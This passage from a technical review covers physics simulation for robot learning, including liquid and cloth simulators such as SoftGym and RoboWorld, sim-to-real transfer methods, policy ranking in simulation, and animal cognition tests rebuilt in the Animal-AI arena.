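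| Task | What the agent controls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a cup of water | The cup's position on a straight line | Closeness to the target, minus a penalty for spilled water |
| Pour water into a second cup | The first cup's position and tilt | Fraction of the water in the second cup |
| Straighten a rope | Two pickers | How nearly the ends are a full rope's length apart |
| Spread a crumpled cloth | Two pickers | Area covered, seen from above |
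| Fold a cloth in half | Two pickers | How well the halves match, minus a penalty for dragging the cloth away |
| Drop a cloth flat on the floor | Two pickers that must stay above a certain height | Closeness of each particle to its place in the flat cloth |

Some of these tasks reward movements that would have no purpose with a rigid object. If the agent simply lets go of the cloth in the last task, it lands crumpled, so the agent has to swing it first. In the first task, the agent has to accelerate gently. Under a steady acceleration a, the surface of the water tilts, and at the back wall of the cup it rises by

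rise = (cup width / 2) × a / g

Water in a cup 10 centimetres wide, filled to 2 centimetres below the rim, spills when steady horizontal acceleration exceeds 3.9 metres per second squared. If the cup starts abruptly, the water spills at a lower acceleration because it overshoots before it settles. If a simulator represented the water as a blue disc painted inside the cup, an agent could accelerate at any rate without spilling anything.

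Lin and colleagues trained most of their agents for a million steps, which took about six hours of computing per run, compared with at least 35 hours on a real robot. On many tasks, agents that learned from images did much worse than those given the true state of the material. For some agents, that state was a short summary, such as the positions of a cloth's four corners or of ten points along a rope. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out the material's state from images, and better physics wouldn't have removed it.

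The simulation simplifies how the agent holds objects. The agent moves the cup directly, without a hand, and the water can't push it off course. The agent therefore can't learn to judge from the cup's weight how much water is left. To handle cloth, the agent uses a picker, a sphere that moves freely through the air. When the agent activates the picker near a cloth, the nearest particle of the cloth sticks to it until the agent releases it. Lin and colleagues designed the picker this way so that researchers could study how to plan a fold separately from how to grasp, and they also created tasks with simulated robot arms.

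An agent trained with a picker doesn't learn how hard to pinch, how to get a finger under an edge, or how to lift one layer of cloth without the layer beneath it. These can be the hardest parts of handling a real towel, and SoftGym's main tasks don't train a policy in any of them, even if it learns to fold perfectly.

### Later tasks with liquids and cloth

Many later environments also avoid simulating how a robot grips an object. In Aggarwal and Welleck's comparison, one garment simulator holds cloth by attaching blocks to it, and another environment locks the nearest point of a bag to a suction cup. In PlasticineLab, a set of tasks with dough-like material, the agent moves a rolling pin without an arm.

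Some later simulators added behaviours that SoftGym lacked. One FluidLab task is to mix a sugar cube into coffee. The simulator treats the sugar as a thicker liquid, and the reward depends on how far it spreads, so stirring raises the reward. ManiSkill2 (2023) gave the pouring task to a simulated robot arm with a bottle and a beaker. The arm must fill the beaker to within 4 millimetres of a target level, which is about 15 millilitres in a beaker 7 centimetres across, and spill fewer than 100 particles.

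More recent systems often train by imitation instead of trial and error. *WorldComposer* uses finite elements for soft foods, in addition to position-based dynamics for garments and poured water. A scripted program carries out each task in simulation, and a policy learns to copy the recordings. The researchers trained one kind of policy on 100 recordings, and then on the same 100 plus 200 more with varied rooms and objects. These are the success rates in simulation with objects that the policy had not met:

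| Task | 100 recordings | 300 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 46% | 70% |
| Fold cloth | 29% | 47% |
| Cut a sausage | 86% | 90% |
| Assemble a burger | 47% | 58% |

The improvements came without any change to how the simulator calculates water or cloth. The second policy also had three times as much data, so the improvements can't be attributed to variety alone.

The pouring test is lenient. A trial succeeds if more than 60% of the particles enter a box drawn around the target cup, so a robot can spill more than a third of the water and still pass. If the cup is round, the corners of the box lie outside it, so water that misses the cup but falls through a corner could also count. Because the policy copies a script, it is unlikely to find a way of pouring that the script's designer didn't think of.

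Gupta and Rohilla's engine, Alloy, supports trial-and-error training with liquid at a reasonable speed. Its pouring test requires three quarters of the water to reach the bowl, which is stricter than WorldComposer's test, but it still doesn't measure where the rest goes.

### A glass of wine, in millilitres

RoboWorld, which Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in October 2026, has a much more demanding pouring task. The robot must pour 150 millilitres of red wine from a bottle into a particular glass without spilling or leaving drips running down the bottle, then put the bottle back on its coaster and leave the glass upright. The glass must contain between 135 and 165 millilitres. A program measures the wine in the glass and any spills and drips, and awards partial credit for progress.

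The simulation models each bottle of wine as 93,750 particles, each 2 millimetres across, and calculates their motion with a version of smoothed-particle hydrodynamics (SPH) that solves for the pressure. It also includes several effects that a basic liquid solver leaves out.

One is wetting, or how readily a liquid spreads on a surface. Young's law describes it through the angle θ at which the edge of the liquid meets the solid:

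cos θ = (γ_solid-air − γ_solid-liquid) / γ_liquid-air

Each γ is the energy needed to create one square metre of that boundary. On clean glass, θ is small and wine clings. If the robot pours slowly, the wine follows the lip round and runs down the outside of the bottle, while a faster stream breaks away. The simulation includes this separation and also lets the edge of a drop stick in place, so a drip can hang on the glass.

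Another omission is the air in the bottle. If the robot turns a nearly full bottle upside down, with 15 millilitres of air trapped above 25 centimetres of wine, the air expands as wine leaves and its pressure drops. The weight of the wine adds only about 2.5% of atmospheric pressure at the mouth, so the flow stalls after less than half a millilitre has left. It resumes when a bubble gets in, which is why a bottle glugs. If the robot tilts the bottle only slightly, air can enter above the wine and the stream stays smooth. The simulated bottle empties at a rate that matches a measured wine bottle.

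The wine absorbs light, so a deeper layer looks darker to the camera. The two robot arms stay within the manufacturer's limits on speed and acceleration, and they hold the bottle by friction alone.

Twelve checks compare the physics with theory, measurements or expected behaviour. They include the load of still wine on its container, the force needed to tip a vessel, the moment at which pouring begins and the frequency of sloshing. For a cylindrical glass of radius R filled to depth d, theory gives the frequency of the main side-to-side slosh as

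f = (1 / 2π) × √(g k tanh(k d)),  where k = 1.84 / R

With a radius and a depth of 4 centimetres, the wine should swing back and forth about 3.3 times a second. If the simulated wine swings at half that rate, something is wrong with the solver. Twelve more cases test the scoring program with scenes it must reject.

The particles are still coarse for the finest effects. Each one represents 0.008 millilitres, so the 150-millilitre target contains 18,750 particles, but a 0.05-millilitre drip contains only about six. A film of wine on glass is much thinner than a particle. The simulation is probably accurate enough to distinguish a clean pour from a messy one, but it is less likely to get the path of a single drip right.

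The following table compares the behaviours an agent could learn here with those in SoftGym's pouring task.

| Behaviour | SoftGym | RoboWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming the stream at the opening | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping at a set amount | Only in a harder version of the task | Yes, to within 15 ml |
| Gripping firmly enough | No, the cup moves without a hand | Yes |
| Pouring briskly to avoid drips | No, drips cost almost nothing | Yes |
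| Tilting to admit air | No, the cups are open and the air is absent | Yes |
| Putting the vessel back upright | No | Yes |

RoboWorld doesn't train agents to react in time to stop pouring, as they would have to with a real bottle. Its physics advances only while the robot carries out a command, so the wine hangs in mid-air while the agent works out the next one.

### How the RoboWorld simulations were checked

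Coding agents built the wine simulation and the other 24 in RoboWorld, and other agents audited them in three rounds. One auditor tried to break each simulation using only valid robot commands, and it found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a cooking simulation, a tilted pan lost most of its sauce through its steel wall. In the same simulation, when the robot lowered a bowl past the edge of the counter, the sauce stayed floating at counter height. The building agent repaired such faults, which would otherwise have taught a policy the wrong behavior for liquids.

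For an overall verdict, Aggarwal and Welleck had Claude Opus 5.5 compare each RoboWorld simulation with the strongest earlier simulation of the same kind, without telling it which was which. It preferred RoboWorld's physics in 76% of comparisons. Since the same model built RoboWorld, this is weaker evidence than the physics checks.

Simulating the extra physics can be slow. SoftGym ran about four times faster than real time, whereas the auditors accepted simulations up to 200 times slower than real time. At that limit, simulating a 20-second pour takes more than an hour, compared with 5 seconds in SoftGym, and trial-and-error training over hundreds of thousands of episodes is hardly possible.

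So far RoboWorld shows more about which tasks its physics makes possible than about what agents learn from it. Three leading language models, controlling the robots through commands, completed none of its 25 test tasks, and the best model completed 32% of 25 easier ones. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a small policy on 1,000 recorded demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 0 to 53%, but the tasks were limited to opening a gift box and taking a block out of one.

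In a towel-folding simulation, GPT-6 Astra tried for more than four hours to hold a towel with both grippers at once. A second model, which could read the exact state of the simulation, then suggested folding in stages with one gripper, so that the table supported most of the fabric. GPT-6 Astra switched to this strategy and succeeded about 40 minutes later. In SoftGym, an agent can hold a cloth at two points by activating two pickers, so it would never have faced the problem that led to the new strategy.

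In a titration, a chemist adds drops to a flask until the colour changes. An earlier simulator changes the colour of the whole solution at once. In RoboWorld, each particle carries its own chemicals, so pink appears where a drop lands and fades as the robot swirls the flask. Of the two, only RoboWorld gives an agent a reason to swirl the flask or to add the last drops slowly.

### Does more detail change what agents learn?

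These contrasts suggest, but don't prove, that simulating materials in more detail leads to different behaviour, because SoftGym and RoboWorld also differ in their robots, rewards and kinds of agent. A proper test would train the same policy once with a detailed material and once with a simplified one, keeping everything else the same.

The rope experiment in *DeformX* compared training with a chain of rigid links and training with an elastic rod. Both policies learned to swing the rope at a target. Training with the elastic rod made the swing more accurate but didn't produce a new kind of behaviour.

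There is therefore little direct evidence that fidelity changes what agents learn. An agent can't discover pouring through reward in a world without liquids, but how much detail it needs beyond a basic liquid is an open question. Other improvements may matter more. Without changing the physics, Wang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on 391 tasks of all kinds from 28% to 45% by giving it the exact state of every object, to 53% by allowing unlimited restarts instead, and to 68% by doing both.

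RoboWorld's wine-pouring task could test whether training needs trapped air and wetting. Researchers could make a second version without them, train one policy in each version with the same robot and reward, and then try both policies in the full version. The policy trained in the simplified version would probably learn to tip the bottle steeply, because that fills the glass quickly and never causes drips there. In the full version, the same motion should make the wine glug and overshoot the target. If the policy still poured 135 to 165 millilitres cleanly, the extra physics was unnecessary for this task. The researchers would have to compare the policies after equal numbers of episodes and again after equal computing time, because the simplified version allows far more practice per hour of computing.

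## Robots trained in simulation and tested in the real world

A policy can do fairly well in simulation and fail completely on a real robot. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used the MuJoCo simulator to train policies for a robot arm to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target. One policy was trained with a single fixed set of masses, friction values and delays. It succeeded in about half of the simulated trials in which these values varied, but in none of 10 trials on the real arm. A policy of the same design trained with varied values succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials.

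Researchers commonly vary the simulator's physics, fit the simulator to recordings of the real robot, or train a neural network to imitate a part that the engine doesn't model. Most successful projects combine these remedies.

### Fitting the simulator to recordings

In system identification, researchers record the commands sent to a real robot and the motion that follows. They send the same commands to the simulated robot, measure how far its motion differs, change the simulator's parameters and repeat. If ξ stands for the parameters, the search looks for the values that minimise

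Σ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t, ξ)‖²

where x is the position at time t. Acosta and colleagues fitted three engines to tosses of a cube in this way.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, fitted the stiffness and damping of a simulated arm's joints. They measured error as the average distance between the real and simulated grippers plus the average difference in their rotation. When the simulated gripper repeated the commands from a successful real grasp, it missed the drink can before fitting and picked it up afterwards.

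A recording can fit several sets of parameters equally well. Suppose a 10-newton push accelerates a real box at 1.08 metres per second squared. The box could have a mass of 2 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.4, or a mass of 1 kg and a coefficient of 0.91. A second push of 12 newtons would distinguish them, because the heavier box would accelerate at 2.08 metres per second squared and the lighter one at 3.08.

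The same difficulty is much larger for a whole robot. *Genie Sim Benchmark*, from November 2026, describes a seven-jointed arm with 98 unknown values that the researchers had to estimate. They first moved each joint back and forth at constant speed. Gravity pulls a joint the same way in both directions while friction reverses, so half the difference between the two motor torques is the friction. They then swung the joints at several frequencies to estimate the inertia of the motors, and finally moved all seven joints together to estimate the masses of the links. On a separate 33-second recording, the simulated joint angles were typically off by 0.4 to 2 degrees.

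### Varying the physics during training

Domain randomisation leaves the exact values open. At the start of each episode, the training program draws the physical parameters ξ at random from a distribution p, and training maximises the average return over all of them:

J(π) = E over ξ from p [ E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] ]

Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters. The puck's mass ranged from 100 to 400 grams and its friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5.

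Suppose an agent has to push a 2 kg box across a real floor with an unmeasured friction coefficient of 0.55. In training, each episode uses a random coefficient, spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6. A policy that always pushes with 10 newtons can't move the box when the coefficient exceeds 0.51, so it fails in 30% of episodes. Pushing with 12 newtons works in every episode, because friction never exceeds 11.8 newtons. Training therefore favours the stronger push, which also works on the real floor.

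No single strength of shove will slide the box to a mark at every level of friction. A box that leaves the paws at 2 metres per second slides 68 centimetres when the coefficient of friction is 0.3, but 34 centimetres when it is 0.6. The policy needs memory so that the agent can nudge the box, observe how quickly it slows and then choose how hard to shove it. Peng and colleagues found that memory also helped on the real arm, where their best policy, which had memory, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials.

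Suppose the real floor has a loose rug that bunches up in front of the box. The resistance starts at 8 newtons and rises by 2 newtons for every 10 centimetres the box moves. In the engine, friction on the box is μ × 19.6 newtons however far it has moved, so no range of μ values can reproduce the rug's effect. An agent that pushes slowly with 12 newtons gets stuck after 20 centimetres. If it has learned to push harder whenever the box stops, it may still get through. But it was never rewarded in training for smoothing out a rug, and a wider range of friction values wouldn't change that.

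Randomisation can compensate for a missing effect only when the effect resembles something in the training range, but this happens more often than one might expect. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, the policy succeeded in 91% of trials, although the simulation did not model a crumpling bag.

### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

Choosing the ranges is difficult because ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real robot, while the policy may learn nothing from ranges that are too wide. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice for a five-fingered hand at OpenAI.

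The training program starts with one simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand, and adds variation only as fast as the policy can cope with it. It regularly picks one parameter, sets it to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. If the average score over several tests is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range a little. If the score is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.

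The researchers first compared methods by having the hand turn a block, with a maximum score of 50 successful turns in a row. With ranges chosen by hand, the policy averaged 42.5 in simulation but only 2.7 on the robot. With automatic ranges and the same training time, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the robot. A much longer training run reached 32 on the robot.

For the Rubik's cube, the simulated hand practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them. On the real hand, the best policy completed at least half the moves needed to undo a full scramble in six of 10 trials, and all the moves in two.

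The simulated cube consisted of 26 rigid pieces. A real cube gives a little, which lets a face turn even when its neighbour isn't quite straight. The researchers tried adding springs to imitate this, but found that MuJoCo's soft contacts already had a similar effect. Soft contacts make a held object creep, but here the approximation was useful. The researchers had to add other effects by hand, including delays and looseness in the motors' gearing. They also used random neural networks to disturb the simulation, as a substitute for effects that were still missing.

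A policy that transfers well to a robot can also perform worse on it later. The team's earlier block-turning policy had averaged 18.8 turns on the robot, but it averaged 4 when they ran it again in 2019, presumably because they had since changed the hand.

### A learned model of the motors

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Their physics engine, which used hard contacts and the exact friction cone, was well suited to the robot's stiff links but not to its motors. Each motor drives its joint through a spring and is controlled by several layers of software that add delays, so the torque at the joint differs from the torque the policy commands.

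The researchers replaced this part of the simulation with a small neural network:

torque = network(e(t), e(t − 0.01), e(t − 0.02), v(t), v(t − 0.01), v(t − 0.02))

Here e is the difference between the joint's actual and commanded positions, v is its speed, and times are in seconds. The past values help the network estimate the motor's internal state. Collecting the training data took less than four minutes, because all 12 joints supplied measurements 400 times a second while the robot moved its feet up and down.

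In each time step, the policy chooses target positions for the joints, the network converts them into torques, and the physics engine calculates the motion. On recordings of the trained robot walking, the network's typical torque error was about 1 newton metre, compared with 5.7 for an ideal motor model, which assumes that the joint delivers any requested torque at once.

Hwangbo and colleagues also trained policies with the ideal motor model and with a detailed model they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a step without falling. A policy trained with the learned model followed commands for five minutes without a failure. Another ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than the robot's previous record, and a third got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions. The policies kept working for more than three months, even after the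 robot gained about 2 kg and a new drive with a much stiffer spring.

A learned correction is reliable only near the data behind it. The network's error was about 30% larger on the trained robot's movements than on data similar to its training set. Hwangbo and colleagues limited this risk by simulating the rest of the body with the physics engine, whereas the ANYmal simulators that failed to predict falls were fully learned.

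Legged robots trained in simulation have since learned to handle more than flat floors. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a later version of ANYmal crossed randomly arranged obstacles and climbed onto a platform 90 centimetres high, using the full torque of its motors. By 2026, according to *Closing the Reality Gap*, industry was widely using four-legged and humanoid robots trained in simulation.

### Dexterous grasping in 2026

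The same paper, published by ByteDance's Seed team in January 2026, applies these methods to a five-fingered hand with 12 motors. The policies learned in Isaac Lab to grip objects with a requested force and to keep turning a cube, and then ran on the real hand without further training. The researchers identified four gaps between the simulation and the hand:

- A simulator knows exactly where the object is, while a real robot has to estimate this from imperfect sensors. The team relied mainly on joint angles and touch, and for some cube policies put an orientation sensor inside the cube.
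- Real motors have loose gears, delays and limited torque at high speed. The team varied all the main motor settings between episodes.
- Engines simplify friction and the deformation of soft materials. The team varied friction, damping and bounce, and trained the grip by having the hand catch falling objects, which discouraged grasps that depend on unrealistic friction.
- The hand may meet objects unlike any in training. The team varied the mass, size and shape of the objects and the way they fell.

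To simulate touch quickly, the researchers placed 120 virtual sensors on each fingertip. A sensor registers contact when it lies inside the object, and the force on it is proportional to its depth. The policy receives only the total force on each finger and the average position of that force. This method can't represent forces along the skin, such as those that warn of a slip.

The real hand measures the electric current in each motor but not the torque, which the policy had learned to use. The team pressed on the fingertips in both worlds and found that contact force rose in a straight line with current in one and with torque in the other. They could therefore match the two by dividing each by its maximum:

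current / maximum current ≈ force / maximum force ≈ torque / maximum torque

The motor model also reduces the available torque as the joint speeds up:

available torque = stall torque × (1 − speed / maximum speed)

A motor running at half its maximum speed can produce half its maximum torque. If the joint is very close to its target, the simulated motor applies no torque, which imitates play in the gears.

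In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy made an average of 25 quarter turns in a row before failing, with a range of 8 to 55. In the grasping tests, the force rose steadily with the command, and the hand could hold irregular objects that weren't used in training. The main text doesn't give a success rate for grasping, so the turning results are stronger evidence of reliable transfer.

### Cloth and liquids

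For its cloth-folding robots, *Genie Sim Benchmark* further trained π0.5, a general robot policy, on recordings of real robots doing each task rather than in simulation. It then tested the policy both on the real robot and in a matching simulation. The score is the average share of the task's stages that the robot completed.

| Task | Score on the robot | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fold cloth (G2 robot) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
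| Fold towel (Arx X5 robot) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Fold clothes in half (Arx X5) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Fold clothes (Arx X5) | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A robot earns credit for a good grasp even if the fold fails, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of towels were folded. The scores also don't measure how well a policy trained on simulated cloth would do. The rope-swinging robot in *DeformX* is a closer test of training in simulation because it learned entirely from simulated ropes.

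Schober and colleagues' pouring robot uses simulation without learning a policy by trial and error. *Genie Sim Benchmark* includes a recording of a robot lifting and tilting a kettle, but treats the kettle and its water as one rigid object of 0.8 kg instead of simulating the liquid. The simulated motion matched the recording almost equally well with any mass between 0.4 and 1.6 kg, so this test could hardly distinguish a nearly empty kettle from a full one.

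### Does simulation rank policies correctly?

Researchers with several candidate policies may want to know which is best before they spend days testing them on a robot. Simulation can help them choose even if its scores are all too low, as long as it ranks the policies in the same order as real-world tests would.

Li and colleagues built a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER to find out how often this holds. Their policies had learned from real recordings, and the tests copied tasks that laboratories had already set up for two real robots. To measure errors in the ranking, they defined the mean maximum rank violation:

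(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ )

N is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. The term wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulation ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 20% of real trials. If the simulation swaps the top two, the violation is only 0.03, because they are almost equally good. If it swaps the bottom two, the violation is 0.37.

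On three tasks with one of the robots, Li and colleagues compared six policies. These are the average results:

| Method of predicting real success | Rank violation | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unused recordings | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| SIMPLER with heavily varied images | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| SIMPLER with images matched to the real scene | 0.056 | 0.924 |

To make the simulated images match real ones, the researchers pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours onto the objects and the robot. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours but succeeded in 29% of trials with one of the corrected versions. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, as it had been in simulation.

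The ranking depended much less on the details of contact. Changing the can's mass, the gripper's friction or the friction in a drawer's joints moved success rates by up to 15%, but the ranking remained good, as it did in a second simulator, Isaac Sim. Errors in the arm's control did more harm. Poorly fitted stiffness and damping raised the rank violation on the can task from 0.03 to as much as 0.10.

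Almost all the objects were rigid, so these results may not hold for cloth. The six policies were also easy to tell apart, since three were the same model at different stages of training, including the very beginning. Ranking policies of similar quality is harder, as the false contacts in Zhou and colleagues' basket tests showed.

*Genie Sim Benchmark* has a wider range of tasks. Across 22 pairs of robots and tasks, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.04. In the 14 pairs where the researchers could compare the simulation before and after system identification, the average difference fell from 0.055 to 0.044. Eight pairs improved, five were unchanged and one got worse.

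However, this correlation is measured across tasks, not across different policies. Suppose policies A and B score 0.95 and 0.90 on an easy real task, and 0.30 and 0.25 on a hard one. If their scores are swapped in simulation, the worse policy scores higher on both tasks, yet the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.99. The result is good evidence that simulated scores show which tasks are difficult, but weaker evidence that they show which policy is better.

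### Five objects in different engines

The same researchers also tested the motion of individual objects by recording a real robot handling five objects, once each, and replaying its commands in several engines. They fitted the contact settings, and the shapes of some objects, in MuJoCo and then used the same values in PhysX. The table gives the typical distance between the simulated and real objects, in millimetres or in pixels of the camera image.

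| Object | MuJoCo, before and after fitting | PhysX, before and after receiving MuJoCo's values |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 40 mm, 25 mm | 39 mm, 26 mm |
| Box of gum | 12.8 mm, 12.2 mm | 11.0 mm, 11.5 mm |
| Sponge | 35 mm, 21 mm | 26 mm, 525 mm |
| Shuttlecock | 20 pixels, 11 pixels | 97 pixels, 97 pixels |
| Pen | 9.3 pixels, 9.5 pixels | 204 pixels, 251 pixels |

The values that improved the simulation of the sponge in MuJoCo left the simulated robot unable to lift it in PhysX. Both engines treated the sponge as a rigid box, and the fitted softness was a setting in MuJoCo's contact rule, which has no exact equivalent in PhysX. With contact settings chosen for PhysX, the robot completed the task, and the error fell to 27 millimetres after the researchers refitted the friction.

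The shuttlecock and the pen rolled away in PhysX before the gripper closed. They also rolled away in MuJoCo when the researchers removed its resistance to rolling. To keep the pen in place in PhysX, the researchers set damping to 500 per second, which would stop more than 99% of a pen's spin within a hundredth of a second. This value corrects the behavior of one engine and wasn't measured from a real pen. The researchers used only one recording per object, so the test can't show whether the fitted values would work for another grasp.

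### Is walking easier because its physics is simpler?

Roboticists often attribute the success of walking robots to the simpler physics of walking. A rigid-body engine suits stiff legs on hard ground better than it suits cloth, which bends, folds and touches itself. The rope experiment in *DeformX* supports this explanation, since the real robot missed its targets by much less after training with the better rope model.

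Simple contact physics wasn't enough for ANYmal. Hwangbo and colleagues trained all their policies with the same rigid-body engine, and those trained without the learned motor model fell at the first step. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck, also a rigid object, and tested the effect of removing one kind of variation at a time from the simulation. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 48% with fixed puck friction, to 29% with fixed timing between actions, and to 25% without simulated sensor noise. With only 12 to 28 trials per policy, the order of these three results is uncertain, but timing and noise clearly mattered at least as much as one would expect friction to.

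Sensing may be an even larger difference between walking and cloth handling. ANYmal's policy mainly needed the state of the robot's own body, which the robot can measure or estimate without a camera. A robot handling a towel has to work out the position of folds it can't see. Even in SoftGym, where the physics is the same in training and testing, agents that learned from images often did much worse than those given the cloth's true state.

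Experiments on real robot hands also show that sensing matters. OpenAI's best policy completed half a scramble in 6 of 10 trials when sensors inside the cube measured its faces, but in 2 of 10 when cameras did. *Closing the Reality Gap* reports two changes that lowered the average number of quarter turns without making the contact physics harder. The average fell from 25 to 1 when the policy had no sense of touch, and to 3 when it kept every sensor but the cube's orientation was described with quaternions, a format in which the same orientation has two descriptions.

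Reward design is a weaker explanation than simplified physics for failures on real robots. It does affect how long a skill takes to develop. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that walking takes about two days of tuning, but they needed about a week for getting up safely. In the cube task, a hand rewarded only for small errors learned to hold the cube still. But a bad reward usually produces a bad policy in simulation too, so it explains why a skill is missing more easily than why it fails on the robot. The exception is a reward that a policy can earn by exploiting the physics engine.

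The folding scores in *Genie Sim Benchmark* are also evidence against a purely physical explanation. Scores in simulation and reality differed by an average of about 0.05 for the four cloth tasks and 0.04 for the other 18. The policies had learned from real cloth, so the comparison doesn't test training in simulation, and folding is slower than swinging a rope. Still, the scores suggest that simulated cloth can be accurate enough for some ordinary tasks.

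A direct test would be to train folding policies on a crude and a detailed cloth model, then run each on a real robot twice, once with cameras alone and once with markers that reveal the cloth's position. Until someone separates the effects of physics and sensing, the simpler physics of walking is best treated as one reason for its success, alongside good motor models and sensors that measure most of what the robot needs to know.

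## Animal cognition tests rebuilt in simulation

A towel-folding robot succeeds if it folds the towel by any method, but researchers in comparative cognition, the science that tests and compares the mental abilities of animal species, usually want to know how an animal solves a puzzle. They therefore give it variations of the puzzle that it should pass if it understands the apparatus, but should sometimes fail if it has only learned a habit. Many of these variations depend on a material such as string or water, so a simulation without that material may allow a version of the basic puzzle but not those variations.

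### The Animal-AI arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a small arena, built in Unity, for giving AI agents the kinds of tests that psychologists give to animals. The agent is a sphere. At each step it can move forwards, backwards or neither, and turn left, right or neither, which makes nine possible actions. It sees through one camera and senses its own speed. It can climb ramps but can't jump or hold anything, so it moves objects only by pushing them.

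Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in a paper with the same main title. The arena is 40 times as wide as the agent and can contain:

- walls and tunnels, opaque or transparent, and ramps, none of which the agent can move
- light and heavy blocks, blocks shaped like a U, L or J, and hollow boxes with an open top, all of which it can push
- green and yellow spheres that serve as food, and red ones that cost reward
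- red zones that end the test with a penalty, and orange zones that drain reward
- dispensers, trees that drop food, buttons and sign boards

Unity's physics engine adds gravity, collisions, friction and air resistance. None of the listed objects bends, tears or flows.

Many animal cognition tests lose little when rebuilt with simplified physics. Mazes need only walls. In the cylinder test, food lies inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an open end instead of bumping into the side. Researchers sometimes close off the arms of a maze halfway through a trial, and Animal-AI reproduces this with a box that starts falling from high above the arena and lands in the middle of the maze at the right time. Tests lose more when the original apparatus contains string, cloth or water.

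### String pulling without string

In a string-pulling test, food lies or hangs out of reach at the end of a string, and the animal can reach the other end. The food moves by

max(0, length pulled − slack)

if the string is intact, and not at all if it is broken.

Psychologists use these properties to distinguish between possible explanations of an animal's behaviour. With two parallel strings, an animal can get the food by pulling whichever string end is closest to the food. If the strings cross, the same habit makes it pull the wrong string. If one string has a gap, an animal that pulls any string pointing towards food can choose the broken one.

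Another possible explanation is that each pull on a taut string brings the food visibly closer, which encourages the bird to pull again. A bird could therefore haul up the food without knowing that the string connects them. Researchers still dispute how much of the behaviour this feedback explains. A slack string tests the explanation because the first pulls don't move the food, so a bird that depends on the feedback should tend to give up.

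The Animal-AI version uses rigid blocks instead of string. Food lies in a red zone, and the agent has to choose the U-shaped block, the only one that can pull it out. This is a reasonable test of choosing a tool by its shape, but it resembles raking in food with a stick more than pulling a string. A designer could imitate a broken string with two separate blocks, and perhaps crossed strings with long blocks at different heights. But a rigid tool has no slack, so once it touches the food, every movement gives immediate feedback.

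Unity could support a version closer to the original test. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) replaced the spherical agent with a four-legged one whose eight leg segments are connected by joints. Short segments joined in a similar way would make a crude string with slack, like the capsule chains that robotics researchers use to simulate ropes. The agent would also need a way to hold the end of the string.

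### Trap tubes and hidden food

A trap tube is a transparent tube with food inside and a hole in its floor. The animal moves the food with a stick, and if it moves the food the wrong way, the food drops through the hole into a trap and is lost. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amanda Seed and colleagues tested rooks on this task and then on rearranged tubes with the same working parts. A rook that had only learned to pull from one side should have failed on the new tubes. Some of the rooks solved them within a few trials, which the experimenters took as evidence that these rooks understood the cause.

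In the Animal-AI version, the agent can push either of two blocks, and one of them knocks the food into a red zone. The real trap works because the food loses its support, whereas the simulated trap is a coloured region that penalises the agent for entering. An agent could therefore pass by learning to keep the green food away from red areas, without learning anything about falling.

Missing physics isn't the cause here, since rigid-body engines simulate falling well and a designer could leave a real gap between two raised platforms. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz made a similar change in their avoidance test, replacing penalty zones with holes in the ground because holes are more realistic.

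*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) compares some of its tests with ones in which primates have to find food under a cloth or a board. The food makes a bump in the cloth or tilts the board, which reveals where it is. A ramp can stand in for the tilted board, but cloth is harder to replace. A designer could place a solid lump on the floor to look like covered food, but the lump would stay there after someone removed the food, and the agent couldn't lift a corner to look.

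### Aesop's fable without water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery turned this into an experiment with rooks in 2009. A worm floated out of reach in a tube of water, and the birds could raise it by dropping in stones. Lucy Cheke, who later helped create Animal-AI, ran a version with Eurasian jays.

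The physics is simple as long as the object sinks:

rise = volume of water pushed aside / area of the water surface

A solid 10 cm³ stone in a tube with a cross-section of 20 cm² raises the water by 0.5 cm. If the food is 3 cm out of reach, the bird needs six stones.

According to Shanahan and colleagues, the main aim is to find out whether birds can tell useful objects from useless ones, and how far they understand the causes involved. Experimenters have offered birds a choice between water and sand, between objects that sink and objects that float, and between solid objects and hollow ones. In their 2014 tests of New Caledonian crows, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues also varied the width of the tube and joined two tubes under a cover, so that a stone dropped into one raised the water in the other.

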